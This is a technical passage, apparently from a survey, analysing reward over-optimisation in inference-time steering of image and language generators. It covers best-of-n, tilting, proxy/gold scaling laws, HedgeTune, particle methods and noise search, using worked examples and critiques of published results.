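| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 4 | −3 |

To tilt this distribution, multiply each share by exp(λ r). At λ = 2 the products are 0.900 for ordinary images, 0.099 × e⁴ = 5.405 for good ones and 0.001 × e⁸ = 2.981 for exploits. They add up to 9.286. Dividing by that total gives shares of 0.097, 0.582 and 0.321, so the mean of h is 2 × 0.582 − 3 × 0.321 = 0.20. The same steps at other strengths give:

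| λ | Share of exploits | Mean r | Mean h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1.33 | 0.081 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.321 | 2.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 3.59 | −2.01 |

The held-out reward peaks near λ = 1.33, where its covariance with r passes through 0. As λ increases, steering first mostly replaces ordinary images with good ones, then mostly replaces good images with exploits. Transfer is 0.73 at λ = 1, 0.55 at the peak, about 0 at λ = 2 and −0.65 at λ = 3.

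Under best-of-n, an exploit wins whenever the candidates include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A good image wins if there is no exploit and at least one good image, with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. The mean of h is therefore

2 (0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ) − 3 (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| n | Share of exploits | Mean r | Mean h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| 200 | 0.181 | 2.36 | 1.09 |
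| 1,000 | 0.632 | 3.26 | −1.16 |

Under best-of-n, mean h peaks at 1.78 when n = 36, twice its peak under tilting. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while tilting also uses their size. If the exploit scored 40 instead of 4, the best-of-n values of h would stay the same, but exploits would make up most of the tilted samples at a much smaller λ.

A theorem by Dandapanthula and Boffi contains the same contrast. In their example, a generator draws from two equally likely groups, and the reward subtracts R from every sample in one of them. Under tilting, a sample comes from the better group with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows. The best of n ordinary samples comes from the better group with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, regardless of R.

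In the exploit example, tilting does worse than best-of-36 on h because it optimises r better. Best-of-36 has a KL divergence of 2.17 from the unsteered images (the formula gives 2.61, but ties reduce it). At the same divergence, tilting reaches a higher mean r (2.18 against 2.03), but its mean h is only about 0.5.

The correlation between r and h over unsteered images does not predict the reversal. It is 0.93 in the exploit example, much higher than the 0.5 in the Gaussian example, where h never falls. The examples differ in the average h at each level of r. In the Gaussian example this average is 0.5r, so it keeps rising with r. In the exploit example it rises from 0 to 2 and then drops to −3 as r increases.

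This average matters because tilting and best-of-n reweight images by r alone, so the mixture of images at any given r stays the same. If the average h never decreases as r increases, the covariance can't become negative, and stronger steering of either type can't lower h. A reversal requires a range of r over which the average h falls, and steering strong enough to move a good share of the images into that range.

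Such a range is easy to overlook. A batch of 200 unsteered images has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no exploit, in which case r and h would agree on every image.

### Proxy and gold rewards in language models

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from a study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Comparing a learned reward with human preference at many steering strengths would have required many human labels, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The proxy provided the seen reward, and the gold model provided the held-out reward.

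In the main experiments each proxy learned from 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against it, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d (α − β d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve rises from 0, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. It predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, β log d replaced β d.

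The formula combines the behaviour of the two worked examples. With Gaussian scores, the gain is proportional to √KL under tilting and nearly so under best-of-n, which matches the αd term. The β term bends the curve down. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the curve turned down.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error alone would do. If the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent Gaussian noise Z, the average gold reward at a given proxy score lies on a straight line with slope

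Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

A correlation of 0.5 means the noise has three times the variance of X, so the slope is 0.25 in raw points and 0.5 in standard deviations. Because the slope is always positive, this kind of error can never make the gold reward fall. The gold reward did fall, so either the noise had some other form or something else caused the fall.

They thought the main cause was that optimisation moved the answers away from those the proxy had been trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when extra length no longer helps. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiments did not isolate this cause.

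The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado that scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. The proxy score rose at each step. These are single draws, so some of the movement is luck, but they show how little one can predict about a single request from an average curve.

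KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Both improvement in the gold reward and over-optimisation took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning. Changes to a model that affect neither reward still increase the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

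More preference data delayed the fall, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the original policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt.

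The limit from K follows from a general inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives σ√(2K). The limit from M follows from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. Only those responses can contribute to the gain, because the data contain no information about the others. The largest of m Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

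The second step assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other response. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on real networks. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain on 128 new prompts for n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is no real difference. Curves in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better than log M, but for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker for the exact formula.

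In their theory, the gold reward levels off but does not fall. They define the proxy as the average gold reward given the data, so the average gold reward rises one for one with the proxy score. A proxy can therefore be based on far too little data without making the gold reward fall, provided its high scores are right on average.

They recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of candidates would grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain would grow much more slowly, roughly with √(log M). HPSv2 learned from 4.7 times as many comparisons as ImageReward, but its √(log M) is only about 6% larger. Image rewards may not follow the same rule, and these two also differ in base network and annotators.

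### Finding the turning point

If h rises and then falls, the best steering strength is the one at which h peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this strength the hacking threshold and describes when it exists and how to find it.

They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among unsteered outputs, which leaves best-of-n unchanged because it depends only on the order of the scores. They then require that stronger steering shift probability toward higher percentiles, so that for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger density to the weaker one increases with u. Best-of-n meets this condition because the ratio of its densities at n₂ and n₁ is (n₂/n₁) u^(n₂ − n₁), which increases with u when n₂ > n₁.

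They argue that under these conditions the mean true reward has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles. For instance, the mean rises and then falls only if the true reward increases with u at the lowest percentiles and decreases at the highest.

The June 2025 version of the paper claims that the mean of any bounded true reward has a single turning point as the steering strength increases, which is too strong. If the exploit example also includes a fourth kind of image, one in a million, with r = 6 and h = 5, the mean of h is 0.88 at λ = 1.33, −0.50 at λ = 2.5 and 2.98 at λ = 4, so it turns twice. The proof applies a theorem about fixed functions to a function that changes with the steering strength. For tilting and best-of-n, a single turning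 point does follow if the average true reward has only one peak, or only one dip, as the proxy score increases.

The slope at the lowest percentile doesn't determine whether a second candidate helps, because unsteered sampling is already best-of-1, with outputs spread evenly over all percentiles. For example, a true reward could rise from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of percentiles and then decline in a straight line to 0. It would satisfy the conditions for a rise and fall, but its mean would drop from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2. The peak would lie at an n below 1, which is impossible in practice because sampling requires at least one candidate.

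HedgeTune is their procedure for finding the peak. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and it uses them once, before deployment. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and estimates the true reward h(u) at each percentile. For best-of-n it then solves

∫ h(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the derivative of the mean true reward with respect to n. In the exploit example, the solution is n = 35.8, which rounds to the peak at n = 36.

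HedgeTune also works with soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ r). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune again uses the covariance identity, solving for the λ at which the covariance of true reward and percentile within the batch of candidates averages 0.

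The third method it can tune, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson variable) and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the reward is a percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of a tilted distribution with the same mean reward. It therefore approximates tilting using only finished outputs and their scores.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 responses they had generated to one summarisation prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. When only the top 5% of responses were affected, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward.

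They also trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where the gold reward rose and then fell as steering increased, HedgeTune found settings near the peak. In some other runs, steering by the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best setting was λ = 0, which means no steering.

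Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this by allowing a negative λ, which steers away from high scores. They also adjust the weight on the original model's probabilities. On multiple-choice science questions with pictures, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B alone got 63.4% right. They paired it with simulated rewards of varying accuracy and set the weights with 200 calibration questions. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, it favoured wrong answers, so a negative weight made it useful. A version restricted to non-negative weights, which they regard as essentially HedgeTune, could do no better than give the reward zero weight.

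### What carries over to images

The covariance identity and the KL formula for best-of-n hold for any generator, for each prompt separately. Each prompt has its own mixture of ordinary images, good images and exploits, so the held-out reward can start to fall at a different point for each prompt. A single setting tuned on an average over prompts will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

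If h rises on average with r, steering that only reweights images by r can't lower h. This guarantee doesn't hold for gradient-based steering, which can also change which images appear at a given r, for example by adding a pattern that raises the score. If one in a billion of the generator's images has that pattern, the best of 128 will almost never have it, but noise optimisation can still reach such images.

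The experiments with proxy and gold models also had a simpler relation between the two rewards than image studies usually have, because the proxy was trained to predict the gold model's labels. HPSv2 was not trained on labels from ImageReward, so if ImageReward's score falls while HPSv2's rises, either model could be wrong.

HedgeTune could in principle set n for an image generator, with human ratings as the true reward. The rated images would have to include some exploits, because the calibration set would otherwise show no turning point. If exploits are rare, it takes far fewer ratings to include one by rating the winners of best-of-n than by rating unsteered images. If one unsteered image in a thousand is an exploit, about 3,000 ratings are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. In the exploit example, 18% of the winners at n = 200 are exploits, so 20 ratings give a 98% chance.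 Those 20 winners come from 4,000 generated images, but the reward model scores these automatically. Testing the chosen n would then need new ratings.

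## Choosing among samples: best-of-n, noise search and particle methods

Some steering methods only choose among the sampler's outputs, without changing the sampler. In best-of-n, the generator produces every returned image unaided. Other methods choose repeatedly, either by searching near a starting noise that scored well or by dropping low-scoring images before finishing them. Repeated choosing uses information from earlier candidates, but it can also move the results further from ordinary samples.

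### Random search on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues first tested search on SiT-XL, a model that generates 256 × 256 images of ImageNet classes. They used a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise determined the whole image. What they call random search is best-of-n. They call the network that supplies the seen reward a verifier.

They evaluated the results with two standard metrics, both of which use the image classifier InceptionV3. The Inception Score is

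exp(average over images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y|x) stands for the class probabilities that the classifier gives image x, and p(y) for their average over all images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the classifier's feature vectors for generated and real images:

FID = |m − m′|² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

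The features have mean m and covariance C for generated images, and mean m′ and covariance C′ for real ones. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better.

Ma and colleagues began with "oracle" verifiers, which use the evaluation metric to choose among candidates. For the Inception Score, they kept the image with the highest probability of showing the intended class. For FID, they built the set of images one at a time, always adding the candidate that brought the set's statistics closest to those of real photographs. Both metrics improved substantially as the number of candidates grew. Since both were seen scores, this shows only that the search can improve the scores it selects on.

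They then chose images using more realistic verifiers, which were classifiers based on CLIP and DINO. The seen reward was the classifier's raw score (logit) for the intended class. The Inception Score rose again, but the images became less varied, and with enough search they collapsed toward a few similar pictures. Ma and colleagues called this "verifier hacking".

Variety would still fall if the logits were correct for every image, although the name suggests that the search exploited a mistake. Suppose that one image feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both real and unsteered images, and that the logit rises with this feature. For a single Gaussian feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Keeping the best of ten images moves the mean to 1.54 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.59, so FID rises from 0 to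 2.54. The Inception Score can also rise, because the classifier's predictions are more confident and the set still covers the same classes. The FID oracle avoids this problem by scoring each candidate by its effect on the whole set.

### Searching near a good noise

Ma and colleagues also attributed part of the problem to random search. Because it draws from the entire space of starting noises, they expected it to quickly find images that the verifier overrates. They proposed two local methods that change the candidates only slightly in each round.

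Zero-order search works on the starting noise:

1. Draw a random starting noise, called the pivot.
2. Draw N other noises at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Generate an image from each and score it.
4. Make the best noise the new pivot and return to step 2.

The method needs no gradients. Ma and colleagues also tried following the verifier's true gradient on ImageNet, which takes more compute, and found no significant advantage.

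Search over paths works on unfinished images:

1. Draw N starting noises and run the sampler partway.
2. Make M copies of each unfinished image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise the copies until they are slightly cleaner than the images in step 2 were, score the look-ahead for each and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then keep the best finished image.

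With the DINO classifier as verifier, both methods somewhat reduced the damage to FID while the Inception Score kept rising. This fits the expectation that local search overfits less, but local search might also lose less variety because it optimises the verifier less. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison at equal seen scores.

### Each verifier scored by the others

The experiments with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev allow a closer check. Ma and colleagues used DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately varied and difficult prompts, and generated one final image per prompt. The search budget of 2,880 network calls paid for 96 candidates at 30 calls each. As an additional judge, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, grade each picture from 0 to 100 on five aspects, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality. The results for random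 search with a single verifier were:

| Seen reward | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

The table gives no standard deviations, but it allows an estimate of transfer. If scores for one prompt are roughly Gaussian, the best of 96 images lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, whichever reward does the choosing. The gain from searching for a reward directly therefore measures that reward's standard deviation. For example, choosing by CLIPScore raised ImageReward by 0.25, while choosing by ImageReward itself raised it by 0.61, so transfer is 0.25/0.61 = 0.41. The same calculation for every pair gives:

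| Seen reward | Transfer to Aesthetic Score | Transfer to CLIPScore | Transfer to ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | – | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| CLIPScore | −0.19 | – | 0.41 |
| ImageReward | 0.03 | 0.27 | – |

These figures use the spread among images for the same prompt, because best-of-n selects from those images. The published scores are rounded, so the 0.27 could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.36.

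Ma and colleagues describe the drop in the other score as small, at about 2%, but it is nearly a fifth of what search could have gained on that score. They attribute the drop to verifier hacking, because the Aesthetic Score favours stylised pictures that stray from the prompt and CLIPScore does not measure visual quality.

A weak negative correlation between the Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore could also explain the losses, and more simply. If the scores are Gaussian, transfer under best-of-n equals the correlation between the two rewards, so it should be the same in both directions, and the estimates are close to symmetric. With a negative correlation, the held-out score would fall from the second candidate onward. Detecting over-optimisation requires results at several budgets, but these results come from only one.

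The Gemini grade rose under all three rewards, most under ImageReward, even though two of the rewards lowered each other's scores. Gemini is less closely related to the verifiers than they are to each other, but Ma and colleagues use it as a substitute for human judges, so Gemini and the rewards could both give high scores to image features that people don't prefer.

At the same budget, local search did not generalise better than random search. With ImageReward as the seen reward, zero-order search achieved 87% of random search's gain in that reward but only 69% of its gain in Gemini grade. The figures were 91% and 64% with CLIPScore, and 92% for both with the Aesthetic Score. The differences in grade are about a point or less and come from one image per prompt, so they are only weak evidence that local search is worse, but they don't support the idea that it generalises better on text-to-image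 tasks.

T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether colours, shapes and positions match the prompt, shows the effect of the reward more clearly. Ma and colleagues used 1,800 of its prompts, with two images per prompt and 64 candidates per search. Choosing by the Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.736. ImageReward and the model that scores texture are both built on BLIP, so that gain may partly reflect shared errors. The position score is a more independent test because it comes from an object detector. It rose from 0.243 to 0.315 under ImageReward, 0.299 under CLIPScore and 0.259 under the Aesthetic Score.

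### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo makes random choices among unfinished images instead of always keeping the best. It runs several images in parallel, called particles, and repeats four steps:

1. Move each particle one denoising step forward.
2. Predict its finished image and the reward r̂ of that prediction.
3. Give the particle a weight that grows with the predicted reward.
4. Draw the next set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, so that heavy particles tend to get copied and light ones tend to disappear.

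If a particle moves from x to x′ by an ordinary sampling step, its weight for the step is

exp(λ (r̂(x′) − r̂(x)))

where λ is the steering strength of the tilted distribution. A particle therefore gains weight when its predicted reward improves. The initial weight is exp(λ r̂) for the pure noise. Multiply all the weights along one path, and the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving exp(λ r) for the finished image. This is exactly the factor by which the tilted distribution reweights images.

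The effect of errors in the look-ahead therefore disappears as the number of particles goes to infinity. With only a few particles, an early error can eliminate one that would have become a good image, and later steps can't bring it back.

In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) proposed a version called Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) that needs fewer particles. DAS introduces the reward gradually, a technique known as tempering. It multiplies each predicted reward by a factor τ that rises from 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end.

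Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5, and λ = 2. At full strength, their chances of being picked in each draw are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, so copies of the last particle would soon fill the set. With τ = 0.1, the chances are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. The early, blurry predictions then eliminate few particles, and selection depends mostly on the later, clearer ones.

DAS also uses the reward's gradient, so it does more than select. An ordinary sampling step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. DAS draws from one with a shifted mean:

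μ + σ² λ τ ∇r̂(x)

It then multiplies the particle's weight by p(x′|x)/m(x′|x), where p is the density of the ordinary step and m is the density of the shifted one. This corrects for moves that the generator would rarely make. For example, if the gradient shifts the mean by two standard deviations and the particle lands exactly on the new mean, the correction is exp(−2²/2), or about 0.14. The predicted reward must then have improved enough to offset this factor, or the particle loses weight.

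### What DAS was tested on

Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Aesthetic Score on animal prompts and with PickScore on prompts from HPSv2's dataset. They held out HPSv2 and ImageReward. They also measured diversity by the spread of the images' CLIP vectors and by LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two pictures look.

The comparison set DAS against several fine-tuning methods and three forms of gradient guidance. Fine-tuning generally reached high seen scores but had low diversity and low held-out rewards, while gradient guidance preserved diversity and held-out rewards but hardly raised the seen score. DAS matched or exceeded fine-tuning on the seen score, with diversity and held-out rewards at about the same level as guidance.

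The Aesthetic Score runs are the stronger evidence, because both held-out rewards depend on the prompt and the Aesthetic Score does not. When PickScore was the seen reward, the held-out HPSv2 was closely related to it and might share its errors.

A second experiment limited every method to 1,024 queries of the Aesthetic Score. The methods used the answers to fit a substitute reward and then optimised that. SEIKO, the comparison method, fine-tuned the generator against the substitute, while DAS steered the frozen generator by it. Each method came in two versions that differ in how they estimate uncertainty in the substitute. In the versions that use a linear model for this, the results were:

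| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

DAS scored 0.11 points lower than the other method on Aesthetic Score, the seen reward, but 1.56 points higher on ImageReward, which was held out. The two methods found very different images despite their similar seen scores.

Kim and colleagues also tested the particle method without tempering. It over-optimised even with 32 particles and ended with a low held-out ImageReward, whereas with tempering, four or eight particles were enough for both a high Aesthetic Score and a high ImageReward. Both versions target the same tilted distribution, so at least part of the held-out loss came from the sampler rather than from a flaw in the Aesthetic Score.

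However, the paper's argument that DAS avoids over-optimisation "by directly sampling from the target distribution" is too general. Accurate sampling protects held-out measures only if the target distribution is good. In the earlier invented example with one exploit per thousand images, a perfect sampler at λ = 2 returned exploits 32% of the time. The results for DAS therefore depend on a suitable steering strength, which Kim and colleagues recommend tuning. The same limit applies to later particle methods that keep this kind of target, such as the one in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026).

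A later comparison by Ye and colleagues includes a particle method and cites DAS for it, but the version they describe uses ordinary sampling steps and no tempering. With eight particles and 25 rounds of scoring on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, it reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.36, about the same as the best of 200 images (6.35). Ye and colleagues also found that particle methods lost diversity as copies of a few images took over. These results show how plain sequential Monte Carlo behaves with little compute, but they don't test the claim for DAS, because the comparison leaves out the tempering that DAS's held-out scores depended on.

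### Searching only the coarse noise

Ye and colleagues' method, Spectral Evolution Search (SES), searches only the coarse part of the starting noise. To show why this part matters most, they treat the generator as an ideal denoiser that handles each spatial frequency ω separately. In their derivation, α is the strength of the image signal during sampling and σ is the strength of the noise.

Early in sampling, noise drowns out the image at frequency ω, so the denoiser ignores that frequency. A small change made there to the starting noise shrinks along with σ. Once the signal is as strong as the noise, the denoiser preserves the change, which then grows along with α. The total effect on the finished image is therefore proportional to σ/α at the moment of the switch. At that moment α² P(ω) = σ², where P(ω) is the power of real images at that frequency, so

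effect ∝ σ/α = √P(ω) ∝ ω^(−β/2)

Real images have most of their power at low frequencies. For SDXL's compressed images, Ye and colleagues measured β ≈ 1.29, which means that doubling the frequency of a change to the starting noise should cut its effect by about 36%. When they perturbed the starting noise in eight frequency bands over 100 prompts, the effect did fall steadily with frequency.

SES separates coarse from fine noise with a wavelet transform. Each of its four levels halves the height and width of the coarse part, which leaves one in 256 of the original values to search. The search then proceeds as follows:

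1. Start with an independent Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1 for each coarse value, as in ordinary noise.
2. Draw ten sets of coarse values, combine each with the same fixed fine noise, and generate and score the ten images.
3. Keep the five best sets found so far and refit each value's mean and variance to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then draw the final noise from the fitted Gaussians.

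With a budget of 200 reward evaluations, this amounts to 20 rounds. Each row below comes from separate runs that optimised only the reward named, averaged over five random seeds:

| Seen reward | SDXL, unsteered | SDXL, best of 200 | SDXL, SES | FLUX.1-dev, unsteered | FLUX.1-dev, best of 200 | FLUX.1-dev, SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.07 | 43.30 | 43.53 | 33.26 | 39.50 | 40.18 |
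| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 23.97 | 22.00 | 23.17 | 23.35 |
| HPSv2 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 | 28.08 | 30.10 | 30.68 |
| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.19 | 6.80 | 7.03 |

Best-of-n provides most of the gain. SES adds a further 2% of the best-of-n gain (CLIPScore on SDXL) to 38% (Aesthetic Score on FLUX.1-dev). Best-of-n also beat Ma and colleagues' two local searches on every reward with both generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the particle method reached a higher Aesthetic Score than SES (6.19 compared with 6.11).

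The method depends on its restriction to coarse noise. When Ye and colleagues ran the same procedure on all the noise values, SDXL's Aesthetic Score fell from 6.49 to 5.96, well below the best-of-n score. Five winning images provide too little information about tens of thousands of separate values.

### Five rewards, each held out in turn

To test for reward hacking, Ye and colleagues optimised each of the five rewards in turn and recorded the other four. They present the results as bar charts and report that SES scored highest on the seen reward and "generally" outperformed the other methods on the held-out ones. They take this as compelling evidence that the images had really improved.

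Four of the five rewards use CLIP, so 12 of the 20 pairings of a seen with a held-out reward match one CLIP-based reward with another. Only the eight pairings that involve ImageReward combine different base networks. In four of those, ImageReward is the seen reward and the held-out reward is CLIP-based.

The test is still useful against patterns that fool a single network's weights, because such a pattern would probably not raise four other scores, even if most of those networks have a similar design. But if the rewards share a preference, such as the one for images of White people that Abdel Magid and colleagues found in HPSv2 and ImageReward, steering toward that preference registers as an improvement on the test.

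A steering method can also beat other steering methods on a held-out reward without beating unsteered images. If every method lowered ImageReward and SES lowered it least, SES would still rank first. A claim that a method improves images needs evidence of a held-out gain over unsteered images, and preferably a human comparison as well.

Ye and colleagues offer a second argument, based on the method itself. Direct Noise Optimization can raise a score by adding fine patterns that people either don't notice or find ugly. SES keeps the fine noise fixed, which they claim "physically precludes" such patterns. Their derivation assumes that frequencies don't interact, but this is only approximately true of a real generator, so coarse changes to the noise can still affect fine details in the image.

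Holding the fine noise fixed also does not correct a reward that scores the wrong kinds of image highly. The Aesthetic Score gives higher scores to cityscapes and landscapes, and the coarse noise largely controls a picture's subject and layout. Such an image can score highly without any strange texture and still match the prompt poorly.

In another experiment, they had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, score images in the role of a photographer, an artist, a researcher or a designer. The researcher's instructions penalised background blur, while the photographer's rewarded a realistic depth of field, so a change that raised one judge's score could easily lower another's. Searching for images that scored highly with the researcher removed background clutter, and searching for ones that scored highly with the photographer increased the contrast between light and shadow.

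### How far selection can reach

Selection can only choose from what the generator produces, which limits both its benefits and its harms. If one image in 10,000 shows what the prompt asks for, a batch of 200 will include such an image only about 2% of the time. Ma and colleagues found this limit when they compared generators of different sizes. With a small computing budget, the medium-sized SiT-L with search outperformed the larger SiT-XL without it, but the smallest model, SiT-B, was too far behind for search to make up the difference.

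The same limit makes rare exploits unlikely to get through. Best-of-n can make any kind of image at most n times as likely as before, so if an exploit occurs once in a million images, 40 candidates have only a 0.004% chance of including it. This protection weakens in proportion to n.

Repeated selection weakens it much faster. Suppose a sampler draws M possible continuations at each of T steps and keeps the best. Each choice can make a continuation at most M times as likely, so together the choices can make a finished image up to M^T times as likely. With four continuations at each of ten steps, that ceiling is 4¹⁰, or about a million, although the sampler scores only 40 candidates.

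A search over paths would reach the ceiling only if every look-ahead, including the blurry early ones, favoured the same rare image. In Ye and colleagues' tests, this kind of search scored lower than best-of-n for the same number of reward evaluations, so it evidently fell far short of the ceiling. But a better look-ahead would help it find rare images that exploit the reward as well as rare good ones.

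Searches that change the starting noise can leave the generator's ordinary range. In zero-order search, a step of length d in a random direction raises the expected squared length of the noise by d², so k steps raise it by kd² unless the procedure rescales the noise. A few small steps keep the noise close to typical, but there is no fixed limit like the factor n in best-of-n.

SES also starts from ordinary noise, but as the search proceeds, the fitted means drift away from 0 and the variances shrink, so later candidates become variations on a single coarse pattern. Each refit matches the mean and variance of the five winners, so new candidates have the same average squared length as those winners. The noise can therefore keep a normal length while its pattern becomes one that random sampling would almost never produce.

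Ye and colleagues extended the Aesthetic Score search on SDXL to 1,000 evaluations. Best-of-n levelled off after about 200, while SES kept improving. Their other experiments, including the comparison of seen gains, used a default budget of 200. The longer curve plots only the seen reward, so it doesn't show whether held-out rewards kept rising or began to fall over the last 800 evaluations.

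## Following the reward's gradient

A selection method gets only a score from each image it tries. If the reward is differentiable, the image also yields a gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each value of the noise. Following the gradient can therefore raise the seen reward much faster than random search and reach images that random sampling would almost never produce. Whether other measures also rise depends largely on what the procedure is allowed to change and what keeps the result close to the generator's ordinary output.

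### From the reward back to the noise

One step of the deterministic sampler turns a noisy image x into a slightly cleaner one:

x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x, σ)

Suppose that the reward's gradient with respect to x′ is g′. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to x is

g = (σ′/σ) g′ + (1 − σ′/σ) Jᵀ g′

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's prediction D with respect to its input. The first term only rescales g′. The second requires a backward pass through the whole generator network. Noise optimisation starts from the finished image, where the reward model supplies the gradient, and repeats this calculation for every sampling step until it reaches the starting noise. It then moves the noise a short way along the gradient, generates a new image and begins again.

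Tang, Peng and colleagues introduced Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) in 2024. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, DNO can optimise that noise as well. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, DNO ran for 50 rounds of 100 sampling steps, so each image took 5,000 sampling steps and as many backward passes.

Gradient guidance takes less compute because it goes through the sampling steps only once, with one backward pass through the network at each step. Early in sampling, though, its gradient comes from a blurry prediction of the final image.

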